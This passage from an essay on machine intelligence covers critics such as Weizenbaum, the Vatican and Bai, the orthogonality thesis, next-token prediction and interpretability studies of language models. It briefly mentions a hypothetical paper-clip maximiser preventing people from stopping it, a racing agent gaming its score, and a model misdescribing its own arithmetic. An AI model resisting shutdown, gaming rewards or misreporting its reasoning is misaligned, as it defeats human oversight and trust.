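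According to Weizenbaum, people learn what matters by having bodies and needs, growing up in families, and being treated as human beings by others, and a machine has no such life. When a shy young man asks someone to dinner, his question may express a desperate longing for love, and Weizenbaum doubted that a machine could understand it in that way. But he saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a machine might become. He expected its intelligence to be alien to human concerns, and he concluded that there are tasks we *ought* not to give to computers, even if they could do them. Most of this is compatible with the claim that intelligence is computation, since a brilliant foreigner who knew nothing of our customs might also make a bad judge.

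The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar distinction between reckoning and judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is the kind of calculation computers excel at. Judgment is deliberate thought committed to the truth, ethically responsible and appropriate to the situation. A system with judgment has to distinguish the world from its representation of it, and has to care when the two differ. For example, a navigation program might direct a driver over a bridge that a flood has washed away. The route is correct according to the program's map, but the driver stops because she cares whether the bridge is actually there.

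Her caution is partly a matter of ability. Engineers could add a camera that checks the road against the map. A program that looked for its own mistakes and gave up categories that didn't fit would have much of what Smith describes, though he might still say that it didn't *care* about the truth. He claimed that the methods known at the time, including deep learning, would not lead to genuine judgment, but he didn't rule out that a machine could someday care.

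### The Vatican and the Mencian test

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two of its departments, objects to using "intelligence" in the same sense for people and machines. The note holds that a machine's intelligence is functional, meaning that people judge it by whether its responses are appropriate, however it produces them, while human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person. Following Thomas Aquinas, it says human intelligence works through both *ratio*, which is step-by-step reasoning, and *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, which has to come before any argument can start.

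The note also describes what this intelligence is for. It seeks truth and goodness for their own sake and enjoys them. It develops through the body and through other people, so that someone can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. An artisan who sees a form in a block of wood has it, and so does a friend who knows the right thing to say. Only human beings are moral agents, and following one's conscience is part of exercising intelligence. Machines, by contrast, ultimately pursue goals that people have assigned to them. The note quotes Pope Francis as saying that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, whereas human beings can also decide in their hearts. (Weizenbaum used the two verbs the other way round.)

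Parts of this account rest on the belief that God created human beings in his image, and won't persuade readers who don't share it. The Vatican also argues, without relying on religion, that if we equate human intelligence with what machines have, we may start to value people for the work they can do, and to think less of those who are unconscious or old and ill. This is a good reason not to measure anyone's worth by ability, but we can accept it and still call intelligence an ability, just as we can admire strength without thinking that weak people matter less.

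Bai Tongdong, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, uses AlphaGo to make the objection. In City News Service's *Who Defines Reality* (2026), he points out that the program mastered Go but never decided that playing Go mattered. Many human players started because a parent taught them, but they can change their minds later. Lee Sedol chose to retire in 2019, saying that even the best player now faced an opponent that nobody could defeat, whereas DeepMind withdrew AlphaGo from competition in 2017.

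According to Bai, AlphaGo lacks the moral feelings described by the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, without any thought of reward. Bai thinks moral judgement grows out of such feelings through practice and dealings with other people, and that no rulebook, however large, could replace it. He proposes a "Mencian test" and then asks whether a machine that recognised suffering and responded perfectly would have moral intelligence or only simulate it. The Chinese room argument raises the same question about understanding.

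The remark about rulebooks, like Dreyfus's objection to explicit rules, is weaker against programs that learn. Bai's emphasis on practice may even suggest that a machine could acquire some judgement through practice, though it would still be unclear whether practice without feelings is enough.

### Intelligence without wisdom

One reply is that McCarthy defined intelligence, not wisdom. A forger who fools experts is intelligent, even if he would have done better to paint his own pictures. We often describe people as clever but foolish, or clever but wicked. Critics who think intelligence also requires good goals may be describing a different virtue.

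David Hume gave this separation a philosophical basis in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that we can use reason to learn what is true and what will lead to what, but that reason can't by itself make us want anything. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. On this view, someone with terrible aims may be making no mistake in reasoning.

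In a 2012 article, Nick Bostrom extended the idea to machines as the *orthogonality thesis*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system has for its own sake. A machine far cleverer than any person might have the sole final goal of making as many paper clips as possible. It could work out that people dislike this, and why, and use that information to keep them from stopping it. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that such goals are likely, or that training never links abilities with particular goals.

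Derek Parfit thought some aims are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about all pain in the usual way except pain that will come on a future Tuesday. The man will choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will feel just as bad as on any other day. Most people would say something has gone wrong with his thinking. Bostrom replies that by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this man could have plenty of that.

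The answer is consistent, but it makes the thesis useless as an objection to the Vatican's view or Bai's. Intelligence defined as skill with means can obviously accompany foolish ends. But if the definition includes good judgement about ends, the paper-clip maker isn't fully intelligent, however dangerous it is. The two sides can agree about everything the machine would do and still disagree about whether to call it fully intelligent.

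### Whether a program could judge ends

Some critics also think that no program could judge ends, so the dispute is about more than a word. Their claim is hard to assess without looking at how people judge ends. Suppose a woman is offered a promotion she has wanted for years. She imagines the working week and sees that she would miss her son's evenings at home. She notices that she doesn't envy the colleagues who already have such jobs. Eventually she realises that she had wanted the promotion mainly to impress her father, who is dead, and she turns it down.

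At each step she uses information she has to get more. She predicts, compares, finds a conflict among her wishes and traces one of them to its source. Nobody has shown that a program couldn't take the same steps, starting with many goals and dropping those that served only a purpose that no longer existed. Hume could accept all of this, because she judges one desire by others she already has.

The program needs a standard for revising its goals, and its designers supply that standard, as critics will point out. But her standards came from somewhere too. Evolution made her care about her son, and her family taught her what a good life looks like. If a child's intelligence is the child's own, as Block argued, a person's values seem to be their own too. Anyone who disagrees has to explain how people get a standard that neither nature nor other people gave them. The Vatican answers that human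 reason is open to a goodness that exists independently of us. If so, a machine might still learn to recognise that goodness, unless recognising it takes more than reasoning.

Much current software doesn't judge its ends. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there, crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players. A child who found the same trick would probably know that she wasn't really racing. She might carry on for fun, but she could explain what the points were meant to reward.

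Engineers could test for this ability by giving a system instructions that defeat their own purpose and seeing whether it points this out. Language models can sometimes do this, though they may be repeating what people have written about similar cases. A harder test would use purposes and situations that their training didn't cover. If machines kept failing such tests while people passed, the critics would have found a limit on what machines can do. If a machine passed them as reliably as a sensible adult, someone could still object that it hadn't judged anything, because it didn't care how things turned out. That objection is of the same kind as Searle's, and no further test of the machine's abilities would answer it.

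## Whether predicting text can amount to intelligence

Many people make a simpler objection, that chatbots aren't intelligent because they only predict the next word. "Predicting the next word" can refer to the training objective (the score that training is meant to improve), the mechanism (what the trained network does internally to get a good score), or the use someone makes of the finished system, such as translating a letter or repairing a program. A description that is true of the objective may be false of the mechanism and the use. Similarly, natural selection favoured brains whose owners left more descendants, but people also use their brains for activities other than reproduction, such as doing crosswords.

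### One step of training

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it to assign a probability to each token that might come next, a task called next-token prediction. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", which could continue with "deserved" or "expected" but is unlikely to continue with "apocalypse". Suppose a model assigns these (invented) probabilities, with the rest spread over the remaining words.

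| Next word | Probability | Penalty if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|
| deserved | 0.40 | 1.32 bits |
| expected | 0.35 | 1.51 bits |
| wanted | 0.15 | 2.74 bits |
| apocalypse | 0.000001 | 19.93 bits |

The penalty, called the *log loss*, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If that word is "expected", the penalty is 1.51 bits. A separate program then works out how much each of the network's connections contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly. If the probability of "expected" rises to 0.45 as a result, the penalty for the same sentence falls to 1.15 bits. Training repeats this step over a vast amount of text.

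A model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match what people write, so exaggerating the likelier word makes its score worse. Suppose that in contexts like this one, people write "deserved" 60 percent of the time and "expected" 40 percent. A model that assigns 0.6 and 0.4 has an average penalty of 0.97 bits, while one that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has an average penalty of 1.42. The objective doesn't specify how to arrive at the probabilities. A network might get them by keeping something like a count of phrases, or by representing what professors and students are and how grades disappoint people.

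To write a reply, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model with only this training continues text, which is not always what people want. If someone asks it a question, it might write five more, as if continuing an exam paper. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in an interview transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) that this training teaches a network about the world but doesn't specify how we want it to behave.

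### What later training and written steps add

Developers therefore train the model further. Human workers compare several replies to the same request, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind the workers prefer. For mathematics and programming, an automatic program can check the replies instead. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are right. Each right solution scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. A common form of reinforcement learning weights each solution by how far its score is from that average. It makes the tokens of the right solutions more probable, with a weight of 0.75, and those of the wrong ones less probable, with a weight of 0.25.

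This changes the objective. The model still assigns probabilities to tokens, but there is no existing text for them to match, so they are closer to choices than to forecasts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model this way without showing it any worked solutions after the first stage. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Later that year, Yang Yue and colleagues found that a model without this extra training, given hundreds of attempts at each problem, solves at least as many problems as the version with it. Reinforcement learning of this kind may therefore mostly make models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. That still matters, because solving a problem by luck once in several hundred attempts shows little ability.

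Models also do better when they write out intermediate steps. A transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, does a limited amount of calculation for each token. To determine at once whether a string of 1,000 digits contains an odd number of 1s, it has to process the whole string in a fixed number of layers. If it can write EVEN or ODD after each digit, each new word depends only on the previous word and the next digit, which is the rule the wooden rocker follows, and the text serves as its memory. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved that, on widely held assumptions, transformers can solve some kinds of problem only if they write such steps. So a machine that only produces the next word can carry out a long computation one word at a time.

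### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on text can't learn what the text means, however much of it there is. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. What people communicate is usually about something outside language, such as the window in "Open the window!" The training text contains only *form*, which they define as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. It therefore supplies only the e's, and they argue that nobody could work out the pairs from those alone.

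They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is good at statistics, and in time he learns to predict B's replies. Then he cuts the cable and answers A himself. He does well as long as A only chats about her day. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, he doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in reply to similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks, and the octopus can't give her the advice she begs for.

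Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots have given sensible advice in such emergencies for years. This doesn't quite refute their argument, because people have written a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus had only overheard two islanders' small talk. Bender and Koller also foresaw that more text would give better imitations, but they argued that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That follows only if the octopus has no general method for replying, like the one people use for multiplication.

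In another of their examples, a model is trained on the text of all the Java programs on GitHub but is never shown one running. They say it would be absurd to expect it to work out a new program's output, because its training data never showed what programs do. They accept that some of this code includes tests that state the right output for a given input, and that a model able to recognise these tests might learn something of what Java means. A similar point applies to ordinary language, since much writing describes what happened when somebody did something.

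Text can contain a surprising amount of information about things that a reader has never perceived. In Sutskever's example, a network that had never received an image could still tell that red is closer to orange than to blue. Bender and Koller could answer that the network knows how the words are related without knowing which colour any of them names. Similarly, a map without place names shows how towns lie in relation to one another but not which towns they are. However, a traveller who recognises two or three of the towns can usually work out the rest. If a model learns from text how words are related, it might likewise need only a little contact with the world to connect them to things.

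Most current chatbots have had that contact, because developers also train them on images, people's preferences between replies, and the results of running code. Bender and Koller write that a model might learn meaning from such data, to the extent that the data reflects what people intend. Their argument concerns systems trained only on text, so even if it is sound, it doesn't apply to most of the systems people now argue about.

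In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the objection its popular name when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot". They said it stitches together sequences from its training text according to how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning. This claim concerns how the model works as well as how it is trained, so evidence about what happens inside the network can count against it.

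### Sutton's objection about goals

Richard Sutton uses McCarthy's definition to argue that language models aren't intelligent. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he said that a system without goals is just behaving. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton disagreed because he thinks a goal has to involve changing the world: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

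He is right about the first stage of training, because the text already exists and no prediction can alter it. But a finished model's words have effects, and some models pursue goals in the sense that William James illustrated with his frog. Suppose an AI agent is told to make a program pass its tests. If its first repair fails, it reads the error message and tries something else, until the tests pass. It would be hard to predict the agent's behaviour without ascribing that goal to it. Patel made a similar point about models that solve Olympiad problems. Sutton conceded that they can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thought mathematics was a special case, because its consequences can be calculated, whereas those of acting in the physical world have to be learned. Repairing a stranger's software is somewhere in between, since nobody can foresee everything the software will do.

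The programmer chose the agent's goal, but McCarthy's definition doesn't specify where goals come from. As a commenter quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton* puts it, "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable".

Sutton's other complaint is that a language model can't be surprised. If a user's answer is unexpected, the model doesn't change as a result. Patel objected that models often notice halfway through a problem that an approach isn't working and start again. They also learn to predict both sides of a conversation, since their training text contains both. But within a conversation they only have more text to read, and their connections stay as they were. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton emphasises that the weights never change in use, and the accompanying summary reports his estimate that language models represent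 about a quarter of intelligence. (He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning, and he was talking to investors.)

McCarthy's definition doesn't require lasting improvement, and the chess master who can't form new memories still plays intelligently. But the lack of lasting improvement is a real limitation. An assistant who forgot each day's work overnight could read his own notes every morning. He could learn from them which customers dislike phone calls, but they would help him less in sensing when a customer is about to leave, which a colleague learns to do over several months. A model can also keep notes, and developers can retrain it from time to time, but neither is the same as learning on the job.

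Patel and Sutton also disagreed about imitation. Patel thought children learn much by copying, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that nobody could reason out how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning, which squirrels do without any schooling. Their dispute is about the best way to build an intelligent machine. McCarthy's definition covers any system that can achieve goals, whether it learned how by copying or by experiment.

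### Detective novels and compression

Sutskever thinks that predicting text well enough requires understanding it. His example is a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and names the murderer. Sutskever argues that a model must have understood the story to predict that name well.

The example shows what perfect prediction might require, but training only weakly favors learning to do it. If the novel has five suspects, a model that gives each an equal chance incurs a penalty of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, on the murderer's name. If the novel has 100,000 words and the average penalty is 3 bits per word, the total is 300,000 bits. Solving the crime would reduce this by less than a thousandth of one percent (somewhat more if a confession follows). Better grammar, or a better idea of how characters talk, would reduce it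 far more. The model could also do well on the name by picking whoever seems least likely, as many readers do. Small reductions add up over thousands of novels, so a model may eventually learn to follow clues, but we can't infer from a low average penalty that it has.

The link between prediction and compression is exact. Suppose we want to store 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. If we know nothing about which words are likely, each needs about 15.6 bits, for a total of 15,600. If a model predicts them with an average penalty of 3 bits, a standard coding method can store them in about 3,000 bits by giving short codes to words the model gives a high probability. Anyone with the same model can recover the text. Sutskever infers that a network which compresses text very well must extract the "hidden secrets" in it, and eventually a representation of the world the text describes.

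In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind used a language model trained mainly on text to compress other kinds of data. It reduced pieces of photographs to 43.4 percent of their original size, compared with 58.5 percent for the PNG format, and recorded speech to 16.4 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the audio format FLAC. So the model had acquired some general ability to find patterns. But these figures exclude the model, whose 70 billion adjustable numbers took up far more space than the data. A program can also predict well by storing a long list of facts, and Kolmogorov complexity would include the length of that list.

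Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, goes further in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) and suggests that prediction may be "the whole story". One objection is that a creature interested only in predicting well could sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing would ever surprise it, and starve. People who think of the brain as a predicting machine reply that animals expect to be fed and warm, so hunger is a failed prediction, and they act to make the prediction come true. This may work as a theory of brains, but it still relies on goals and calls them predictions. Agüera y Arcas himself counts influencing one's future as part of intelligence, which is close to what Sutton asked for.

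Sutskever argued in his interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, that a model which imitates people can do better than they do, and there is now experimental evidence for this. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict the moves of chess players rated no higher than 1,000, which is beginner level. The network played at about 1,500 when it chose only moves to which it assigned a high probability. It could do this because players make different mistakes. If three people each find the right move 60 percent of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them will find it about 65 percent of the time.

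### Board positions and planned rhymes

If a network only stitched phrases together, researchers should find nothing inside it that corresponds to the things its text is about. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for such a correspondence in a small transformer trained on Othello, a board game in which players capture one another's discs by trapping them in a line. The network learned to predict the next move from 20 million games, given as bare lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", with no board or rules. It predicted an illegal move about 0.01 percent of the time.

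They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the activity inside the first. The probe got 1.7 percent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 percent when they applied the same method to an untrained transformer. A probe might find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the internal activity to match a board with one disc changed. The network's predictions changed to the moves legal on the new board, with an average of about 0.1 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 if the activity was left alone. The next year Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network recorded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

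Othello is a small world with exact rules, but Anthropic reported comparable results in March 2025 for an ordinary chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers asked for a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features that stood for "rabbit" were already active before the model wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they put in the features for an unrelated word, it wrote a line ending in that word in about 70 percent of the cases they tried. So a model that produces one word at a time may still choose a word several places ahead and write towards it.

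The same study looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer, while another determined that its last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the 1. The model did use a method, but not the one it reported, so its account of its own reasoning is poor evidence of what it did. In October 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described how the same model decides where to end a line in text of fixed width. It tracks how many characters the line already contains, compares this with the usual width and checks whether the next word will fit.

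These results are evidence against the claim that models only ever represent sequences of words. But researchers chose these examples partly because they expected to be able to analyse them, and the results don't show how much of a model's behaviour works this way.

### Enough to predict the usual case

Other experiments have found models that predict well without having learned what a person would expect. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent correctly when the hidden sentence was probable and 13 percent when it was improbable. Its original training to predict likely text was still affecting its answers, even though the right answer doesn't depend on how likely the sentence is.

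A year later they tested o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning. It was much better at the cipher, but its accuracy still ranged from 47 percent on the least probable sentences to 92 percent on the most probable. A person who knew the cipher and worked letter by letter would do about equally well on both kinds of sentence, although people also tend to read the word they expect, which is why they miss misprints when proofreading.

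In a 2024 paper, Keyon Vafa and colleagues compared what a model can predict with what it has learned about the world. They trained a transformer on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York, and it nearly always gave a valid route from one place to another. But when they reconstructed the street map implied by its answers, the map contained roads that don't exist, some of them passing over other roads. When they closed one percent of the streets, the share of valid routes dropped from almost 100 to 67 percent.

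In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. Newton explained such orbits by a force between two bodies that is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. To see whether the model had found anything like this law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. The formula that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems. Leading chatbots of the time also failed to recover the law from examples of masses, positions and forces, although they could have quoted it.

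Missing Newton's law doesn't show that the orbit model lacked intelligence. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits accurately in 1609 without finding the law. Newton's achievement was to apply one law to planets, comets and falling apples. The experiment shows that predicting orbits accurately doesn't by itself give a model something it can carry over to a different task. Vafa and colleagues found a milder version of this for Othello. When they trained a model further to reproduce the board, the board it produced was often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The model had learned enough about the board for its original task of predicting moves.

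*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, started a public argument in June 2025 about models that write out their reasoning. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave these models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight discs take at least 255 and ten take at least 1,023. Beyond a certain size, the models' success rate fell to zero. The models also wrote out less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, and they did hardly any better when the researchers gave them the procedure for solving the puzzle.

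Alex Lawsen replied that some of the larger puzzles of another kind had no solution, and that listing every move could exceed the permitted length of an answer. When he asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote one. Neither point explains all the failures, because some models had already failed on solvable puzzles whose answers were well within the length limit. But the test partly measures whether a model can avoid slips over many moves. If a model knows the method and gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, it will complete eight discs without a mistake in 77 percent of attempts and ten discs in only 36 percent. Most people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake if they had to write down a thousand moves.

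In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported solving the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They told a small, inexpensive language model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The model could carry out each step reliably enough, but as with the software that connects models to games, the success also depended on a procedure that people had designed.

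Mitchell describes this mixture of strength and weakness as "jagged". One of her examples is that every model Apple researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on arithmetic problems that included irrelevant details. Such details had also misled the models in Shi's 2023 study. She argues that if language models have internal models of the world, these aren't like ours, and the experiments on taxis and orbits support her. Those experiments don't support the stronger conclusion that language models have no internal models of the world, which the Othello experiments make hard to believe.

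### The *Nature* comment and its critics

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson of the university, they define it as ability in many domains (breadth) and strong performance in each (depth). They distinguish three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation of the sort Turing proposed, and in a 2025 test, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. The second is expert work, such as winning Olympiad medals. The third is revolutionary discovery, which almost nobody achieves. They conclude that models have reached the first two levels, and that we call individual people intelligent on weaker evidence.

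Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes some of their answers to objections. They answer the complaint that models have no goals of their own by saying that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers correctly whenever anyone asks, would be intelligent even if it never started anything itself. They answer the complaint that models don't understand the world by saying that this takes only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. This standard is sensible but stricter than it looks. The taxi model failed it when one percent of the streets were closed. Any given chatbot has to be tested against the standard subject by subject.

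In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised Block's objection about stored answers. He argued that when we judge other people by their behaviour, we already know that they produce it roughly as we do, but we don't know this about computers. He is right that the process matters, but we don't have to rely on behaviour alone, because researchers can now look inside a network and change its parts, as they did with the Othello board. So far they have found neither a table of answers nor a copy of human thought.

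In *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies *Nature* later published, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models aren't comparable, because nobody fully understands how minds work, whereas engineers built the models and know how they operate. He concludes that token prediction is enough to explain what models do, without mentioning intelligence. He adds that we could credit a machine with general intelligence only if it did something its known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

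This argument confuses the training objective with the mechanism. Engineers know what they trained the network to do, but they had to run experiments to find out that it plans rhymes. Bergen says of the models that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's condition would also exclude every possible program, since a program's mechanism explains everything it does. And if neuroscientists explained how nerve cells produce a physicist's ideas, the same reasoning would imply that she had never been intelligent. Anyone who thinks intelligence is computation expects a mechanism to explain it fully, and will want to know what that mechanism can do.

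Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also replied, and published a longer version, which Marcus introduces in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They think Chen and colleagues mistake good test scores for the flexible competence that "general intelligence" originally meant, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition. They mention a study in which people and language models judged how reliable various news sources were. The two groups often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers even if the uncertainty was stated outright in the material. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that if the available tests don't cover all the requirements for general intelligence, better scores aren't evidence that a system meets them.

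These criticisms are stronger than Vannacci's because they concern what the systems do, but they are also easier for new systems to overcome. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that correct proofs of a few open problems came mainly from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques. That description might also fit much of human mathematics, and machines have produced many more results since. If a later model learned to withhold judgment when the evidence was weak, that part of their argument would no longer apply.

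### The version of the objection that survives

Training networks to predict the next word has produced networks that can keep track of a game board or plan a rhyme, so "it only predicts the next word" is not an objection if it refers to the training objective. It is also out of date as a description of how developers train most current chatbots. Sutton's version fails for systems that change their approach to a goal when something goes wrong, but he is right that a model with fixed connections doesn't learn lastingly from its experience. Bender and Koller's version applies only to models trained solely on text. If someone extends it to systems that behave as though they understood, it becomes Searle's objection.

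A more modest version of the objection still holds. Training rewards whatever is enough to predict the usual case, and that may fail when the case changes. A model trained on a million taxi journeys may give directions as good as a longtime resident's on an ordinary day, but worse ones when a road is closed. This objection applies only to particular systems and abilities. Anyone can test for these failures, and a better system could meet the objection by avoiding them.
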